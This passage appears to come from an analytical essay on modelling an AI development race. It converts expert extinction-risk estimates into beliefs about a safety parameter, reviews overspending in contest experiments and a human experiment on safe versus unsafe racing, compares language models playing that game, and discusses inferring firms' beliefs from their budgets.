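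Risk estimates can be roughly converted into beliefs about A if everyone has the same spending in mind. Suppose the winner uses 0.4 units of safety compute, as it does when both firms believe the true value of A. A 5% risk then means odds of safety of 19 to 1, and 19/0.4 gives a believed A of 47.5. A 10% risk gives 22.5, a 25% risk gives 7.5 and a 50% risk gives 2.5. Amodei's two figures therefore differ by a factor of three in A, and those of Irving and the median researcher of 2023 differ by a factor of 19. The fourfold disagreement in the running example is ordinary by comparison, and a modeller should test at least a twentyfold one.

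The conversion gives an A of about 1.1 at 70%. If two firms both believed this, they would rather leave the race. But Williams is one employee, and his firm may base its budget on someone else's estimate.

The time horizon changes the comparison a good deal. A 10% risk over ten years would become 65% over a century at the same rate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that researchers in the 2023 survey gave a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years, which is only about 1.5% per decade at a constant rate. Estimates also differ in what they count as a catastrophe and in whether they assume that governments will step in, which Williams's estimate excludes.

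Survey results also depend on who answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% to nearly the same question that researchers had answered with 16.2%. The form of the question can matter as much. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers answered the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and concludes that existential threat is not their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a person can put 5% on extinction when asked about it and still name something else as their main worry.

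Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half the variation in their forecasts about AI, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Hinton, for example, said when he gave his 10% figure that nobody knows how to estimate it. A modeller should therefore give each firm a range of possible values for A and vary the width of that range.

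### Do people play the predicted equilibrium?

All five checks assume that firms choose best responses. Economists can test this assumption in the laboratory by giving volunteers money to spend in a contest. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 such studies of the simple contest with identical players. In 28 of them, players spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72%, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10% to 256%. In some studies, players lost money on average. In the two-firm contest for a prize of 1, a 72% excess would mean that each firm spends 0.43 instead of 0.25, which would cut its payoff from 0.25 to 0.07.

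Overspending grows with the number of players. In one experiment that Sheremeta describes, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in a comment with the same title, reanalysed the 30 studies and found that each additional player adds about 21 percentage points. People who play only once overspend by about 45 points more than people who play repeatedly against changing opponents, so experience reduces overspending. Chowdhury and Marini warn that their method falls short of best practice because the data don't allow them to weight the studies by precision.

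Players overspent most in games they played only once, and a race to build an unprecedented technology also happens only once. But the competitors in such a race are organisations with analysts and boards, while most of these experiments used individuals playing for small sums.

An earlier section showed that overconfidence could in theory cause overspending, but Sheremeta emphasises two other causes. The first is error, because players with more money to spend can make larger mistakes. In an experiment with an equilibrium effort of 22.5, players who could spend up to 60 spent 29.3 on average, and players who could spend up to 40 spent 21.0. The second is that people like winning. In another experiment, more than 40% of players paid to compete for a prize of zero, and those who did tended to spend more when the prize was real.

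Sheremeta argues that wrong beliefs about opponents' spending are an unlikely cause of overspending, because a player who expects an opponent to spend more or less than the equilibrium amount should respond by spending less. That is correct for two players. With four, however, each spends 0.1875 of the prize in equilibrium, and a player who expects the other three to spend 0.25 in total instead of 0.5625 should spend 0.25, a third more. So mistaken beliefs about rivals could explain part of the overspending in larger contests.

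Overspending doesn't necessarily overturn a conclusion about safety. Suppose each firm in the running example also values winning for its own sake, at 0.6 of the prize, even if a disaster follows. Performance spending then rises by 71%, close to the median excess in the laboratory, and at the true A both firms lose money. But true aggregate safety barely changes, from 0.743 to 0.745, because one firm's extra performance spending largely cancels the other's. A modeller can add a term like this to any race to check whether the result still holds. Results about total spending will usually change more than results about who should get a subsidy.

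Rank-order tournaments, where the highest noisy output wins, fit the theory better. Sheremeta reports that average effort in them is close to the prediction.

### Experiments with an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment on a race that, unlike those contests, involves danger. It recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5, and Unsafe paid more in every round. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied.

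Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of losing everything, which applied only if they won. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment, and one who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The data supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and a separate test of risk attitudes didn't predict their choices. The game's theory predicts a sharp change between those two levels. If players can only use one of four simple strategies, the equilibrium at 10% and 60% is for both to choose Unsafe throughout, while at 90% each starts with Safe and then copies the other's last move. The 90% equilibrium depends on the threat of copying, because a player who knew that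 the rival would always choose Safe could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once. In a nine-round race, that would carry a risk of only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

The finding in the title came from looking at the data afterwards. Players tended to choose Unsafe more often when behind and less often when ahead, but the strongest predictor was the opponent's last move. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8.

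The evidence about position is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 0.74, but this result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis excluded the player's first move. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated association was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

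The result suggests testing a conclusion in a model with several rounds as well as one with a single choice of budget, since a lead or a rival's last move can matter only when there are several rounds. The experiment is less informative about disagreement, because both players saw the same risk figures and a disaster hurt only the player who caused it. An experimenter could use the same game to study mistaken beliefs by letting each player estimate the risk from a few private test results.

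In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play this game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but still imitated people poorly. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves, human players appeared in all eleven groups, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of them. GPT-5-nano had 95% of its sequences in three mostly safe groups.

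Another test was whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Telling a different story about the same game changed its choices by up to 34 percentage points, but only when the letter P, rather than Q, stood for Safe. Larger models may track the game much better, but a modeller should run the same tests before using any of them as stand-ins for firms. Even a model that passes may play differently from a firm's board.

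### Inferring beliefs from what firms do

Real firms' choices would be better evidence than those of volunteers or language models, if a modeller could work out the beliefs behind them. Budgets alone are often not enough to do that. In the running example, firm 2 spends 1.124 on performance and 0.233 on safety because it believes A is 40. A firm that correctly believed A was 10 would choose the same budgets if a safe win were worth 1.03 to it and a win followed by a disaster were still worth 0.61. Someone who sees only the budgets can't tell whether a firm overestimates A or knows A but hardly minds a disaster.

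Economists who study ordinary industries face the same problem. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) explain in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* that a firm's choices reveal only how much better one option looks to it than another. Without further assumptions, the same choices fit any degree of patience, since a firm might invest because it cares about the future or because it expects a large profit today. Most studies therefore fix the firm's patience in advance and set the profit from one option, such as staying out of a market, to zero. They usually also assume that firms predict their rivals correctly.

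Victor Aguirregabiria and Arvind Magesan dropped the assumption that firms' beliefs about their rivals are correct in a 2020 study of where McDonald's and Burger King opened restaurants in the United Kingdom. Their method needs a variable that affects what the rival does without directly affecting the firm's own profit. They used the restaurants the rival had the year before, which affect the rival's costs of opening more, while the firm's profit depends on the restaurants open now. The method also needs some markets where the firm's beliefs are probably right, and they assumed that these were the ones near the rival's existing restaurants.

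Suppose a chain expects to earn v − c·b from a new restaurant, where b is the probability it assigns to its rival opening one too. A researcher can infer this expected profit from how often the chain opens restaurants in each kind of market.

| Market | How often the rival really opens | Chain's expected profit, inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Near, rival has few restaurants | 20% | 6 |
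| Near, rival has many restaurants | 60% | 2 |
| Far from the rival | 50% | 5 |

In the two near markets, where b is correct, the figures give c = 10 and v = 8. In the far market, 8 − 10b = 5, so the chain believes that its rival opens only 30% of the time. A researcher who assumed correct beliefs everywhere and fitted a straight line to all three markets would estimate c at about 8.5 and underestimate how much the chains hurt each other. In the real data, Aguirregabiria and Magesan also found significant evidence of biased beliefs, and ignoring the bias made competition look weaker.

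According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, biased beliefs are most likely in new markets and after changes in regulation, and researchers have found them in newly deregulated electricity and telephone markets. An AI race is at least as new, but it provides less data than an industry like fast food, where chains make similar decisions in hundreds of towns. AI laboratories compete in one world market and have done so for only a few years. Some studies of single world markets, including those for computer chips and hard drives, address this problem by combining many years of observations with data on prices and costs.

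A modeller of an AI race would also need something that shifts one laboratory's spending without affecting its rival's prize. A change in the price a cloud provider charges that laboratory might work, if the rival knew of it. It would still be hard to separate a firm's belief about A from its expected loss in a disaster, because both affect safety spending. Internal risk forecasts written before the budget decision would help separate the two, and a regulator could ask for them.
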